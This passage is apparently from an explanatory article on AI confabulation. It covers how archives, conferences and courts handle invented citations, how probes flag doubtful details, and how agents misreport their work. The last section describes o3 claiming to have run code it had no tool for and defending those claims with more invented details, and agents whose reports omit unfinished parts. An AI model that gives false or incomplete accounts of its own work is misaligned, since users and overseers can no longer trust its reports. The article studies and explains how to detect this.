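Some errors are harder to catch than others, even with evidence. A typical checker caught 82% of reversed comparisons, such as "higher" for "lower", and 77% of altered numbers, but only 59% of single-word negations. Changing "with head injuries" to "without head injuries", for example, leaves every medical term matching the source.

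### What archives and conferences now do

In May 2026 arXiv clarified that authors get a one-year ban if a paper contains "incontrovertible evidence" that they didn't check a language model's output. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, gave examples that include hallucinated references and chatbot remarks to the user left in the text, 404 Media reports. After the ban, arXiv will take each new paper from these authors only once a reputable peer-reviewed venue has accepted it, according to the statement quoted by FlowingData (2026).

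arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, describes the threshold slightly differently in CERN Courier (2026), as incontrovertible evidence of "hallucinatory AI generation". A nonexistent reference is strong evidence that the authors didn't check their bibliography. It is weaker evidence that a model wrote it, because invented references also spread by copying. Dietterich's version is therefore easier to apply fairly.

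A statistical signal would not meet the threshold for arXiv's ban. Enforcement depends on someone finding the fabricated reference. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reports that research integrity experts support the ban but doubt that arXiv can police it at scale.

In 2026, ACL, a leading conference on language technology, used software to flag possible problems in the final versions of accepted papers. Senior organisers then rejected more than 100 of these papers after confirming that they cited works that didn't exist. Under their stated rule, invented references are grounds for rejection whether a person or a model produced them, so the organisers didn't have to prove which. They later said that affected papers must go through the normal resubmission process.

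It is less clear how much one invented reference reveals about the rest of a paper. Jessica (2026), in a statistics blog post about the 53 NeurIPS papers, asks whether conferences should retract such papers or let the authors correct them. arXiv has stated that nothing in such a paper can be trusted, and the higher rate of invented references in rejected manuscripts gives that view some support. But most affected papers have only one or two invented references among many real ones, and someone who was careless with a bibliography may still have run the experiments properly. An invented reference is a good reason to examine the data and code more closely, though it doesn't show that they are wrong.

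Under the handbook for the main track of NeurIPS (2026), authors are responsible for every reference, and hallucinated citations violate the conference's Code of Conduct. For its separate track of position papers, NeurIPS (2026) used a detector of AI-written text from the company Pangram. The organisers decided to reject 178 submissions (18.4%) and to ask for evidence of substantial human work on another 123.

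That detector checks for signs of who or what wrote a text. It can help enforce a rule about authorship, but it doesn't show whether the text is true. GPTZero's head, Edward Tian, told Fortune (2026) that about half of the NeurIPS papers with invented citations were likely to be AI-generated or had a high amount of AI use. If so, rejecting every paper that looked machine-written would have missed about half of those papers and rejected others whose citations were all real.

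### What a court could accept

Courts have also made the people who file documents responsible for checking them. Connecticut's judges require lawyers and people representing themselves to independently verify all AI-produced citations, legal authorities and evidence, according to Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*. Breaking the rule can end a case. The Florida Supreme Court had issued its own rule on hallucinations in filings by early June, according to *Florida Supreme Court Posts New Rule on AI Hallucinations in Court Filings* (Rabb, 2026). In November the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, required human review of all filings that use AI. *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule* (Henderson, 2026) calls this step unprecedented.

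A judge does not need signs of fabrication in the text to identify an invented case, because a clerk can look up the citation. Such signs would matter more for a claim that nobody can look up. Suppose a chatbot drafts a police report from an officer's notes and includes a confession that nobody recorded. The defence might want an expert to testify that the wording shows signs of confabulation.

US federal judges decide whether to admit such testimony under the *Daubert* standard, named after a Supreme Court case from 1993. Mikros lists the factors they consider, and a stylistic signal for fabrication does badly on most of them:

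| Factor | A stylistic signal today |
|---|---|
| Can anyone test the method? | Yes |
| Have other researchers reviewed it? | Yes, but the results are weak |
| Does it have a known error rate? | Only on test sets, and some of those have flaws |
| Do standards control how experts use it? | No agreed procedure exists |
| Does the field accept it? | The evidence gives it little reason to |

An error rate measured on medical questions would also be of little use for judging a police report. The expert would need tests on reports of the same kind, written by the same model, with results for different groups of writers. Mikros notes that detectors of AI-written text often wrongly flag people who write English as a second language, and a stylistic test for fabrication could have the same bias. The court would also need to know how common fabrication is in such reports, because a false-alarm rate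 of 10% doesn't make it 90% likely that a flagged confession is invented.

*Daubert* applies when an expert testifies. The rules are less clear when a police officer just reports what a program displayed. No rule directly prevents an officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit, an example the law professor Jeffrey Bellin gives in an article summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026).

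The federal judiciary tried to close the gap with a proposed Rule 707. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) contains the latest draft. Anyone offering AI output without an expert would have to show that it helps the judge or jury, rests on sufficient data, comes from reliable methods, and reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case. They would also have to give the other side reasonable notice. Normally they would still need an expert to explain how the system produced the evidence reliably, but in exceptional circumstances a court could accept other proof, perhaps including independent validation tests.

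Critics of the earlier draft objected that "machine-generated" evidence was too broad a category, and some saw no need for a rule yet. Others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, replied that prosecutors were already using such evidence. Bellin's title proposes a "hearsay solution", referring to the rules on statements made outside court, but the committee thinks hearsay law probably doesn't apply, because its remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine a program.

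The committee has put the draft aside for further study. In June 2026 the committee above it also declined to act, according to the law firm Proskauer. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reports that the rule could not take effect for more than three years. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as close to shelving the project. Unless a rule takes effect, the outcome could depend on whether the person presenting a detector's result counts as an expert.

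### Acting on a signal while the model writes

A developer can read a model's hidden states with a probe and act before the user sees an answer. The mildest action is to mark doubtful details in the text. In experiments by Obeso and colleagues, the best probe caught 72% of unsupported names, dates and citations at a threshold that also flagged 10% of the supported ones.

If three of 60 such details in an answer were unsupported, the probe would mark about two of them, along with about six supported ones. A reader who checked all eight would find most of the errors, but readers who kept finding marked details to be correct might soon ignore the marks. If 12 of the 60 were unsupported, about nine of the 13 or 14 marks would be right. Marking therefore works best for weaker models and obscure subjects, where more details are unsupported. A better model would need a stricter threshold, which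 would catch fewer of its errors.

A stronger response is to withhold the answer. In the test by Obeso and colleagues, this removed about half of the correct answers, so Llama 3.3 70B would answer at most about 12 of 100 short questions correctly. That might be acceptable for questions about drug doses, but most people would find it frustrating in a general assistant.

The developer could also use a probe to select doubtful answers for a second check. If the probe sent only a tenth of the answers to SelfCheckGPT, the average computing time would fall from about ten minutes per answer to about one. But SelfCheckGPT would clear many of the stable confabulations that the probe had caught. Searching for a source would be a better second check, as long as the search could detect when it had found nothing relevant.

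Human review is practical only for a tiny share of a large service's output. For a chatbot that gives ten million answers a day, checking one in a thousand at five minutes each would take about 100 full-time reviewers, who would also be reading users' private conversations. Human review makes more sense for a hospital or a law firm, where there are fewer answers to check and mistakes do more harm.

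No developer seems to have published results from using such a probe to catch confabulations in a public chatbot. The experimental figures leave out the cost of collecting new labels for each new model and don't show how users would respond to the marks.

### Agents that report work they did not do

An agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools, can also invent an account of its own work. In *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* (2025), the research lab Transluce found that o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, often claimed to have run code when it had no tool for doing so. In one conversation it claimed to have used a laptop outside ChatGPT. When users challenged such claims, the model often defended them with more invented details.

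Transluce suggests that missing information may be part of the cause. The system discarded the model's private reasoning after each reply, so when a user later asked how it had reached an answer, the model had no record of it. It may then have confabulated by describing what a programmer would typically have done, much as a model fills in a likely author.

An agent's report can also mislead by leaving things out, for example when a missing file keeps the agent from finishing part of a task and the report doesn't mention this.

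An omission like this isn't a confabulation, because the agent had found that the file was missing. It is also hard for the detectors in this field to catch. A report that doesn't mention the missing file may contain only true sentences, so a probe that scores each claim would have nothing to flag. Requesting the report several times might expose the omission, but only if some versions mentioned the file.

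None of the signature experiments described so far covers either kind of report. Semantic entropy and the probes were mostly tested on facts about the world, and Naboulsi's probe for false statements failed when it was applied to citations instead of quiz statements. A probe trained on birthdays and court cases could easily fail on a claim such as "all tests passed".

Agents usually leave better evidence, because the software that runs them can record every command and its result. A reviewer or a second program can then compare the agent's report with this log. If the agent claims to have run the tests and the log contains no such command, the claim is false, however convincing its wording. The log can also show failures that the report leaves out, such as an unsuccessful attempt to open a file. It is less useful for checking claims such as "I reviewed the contract carefully", because it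 can show that the agent opened the contract but not how well it examined the terms.
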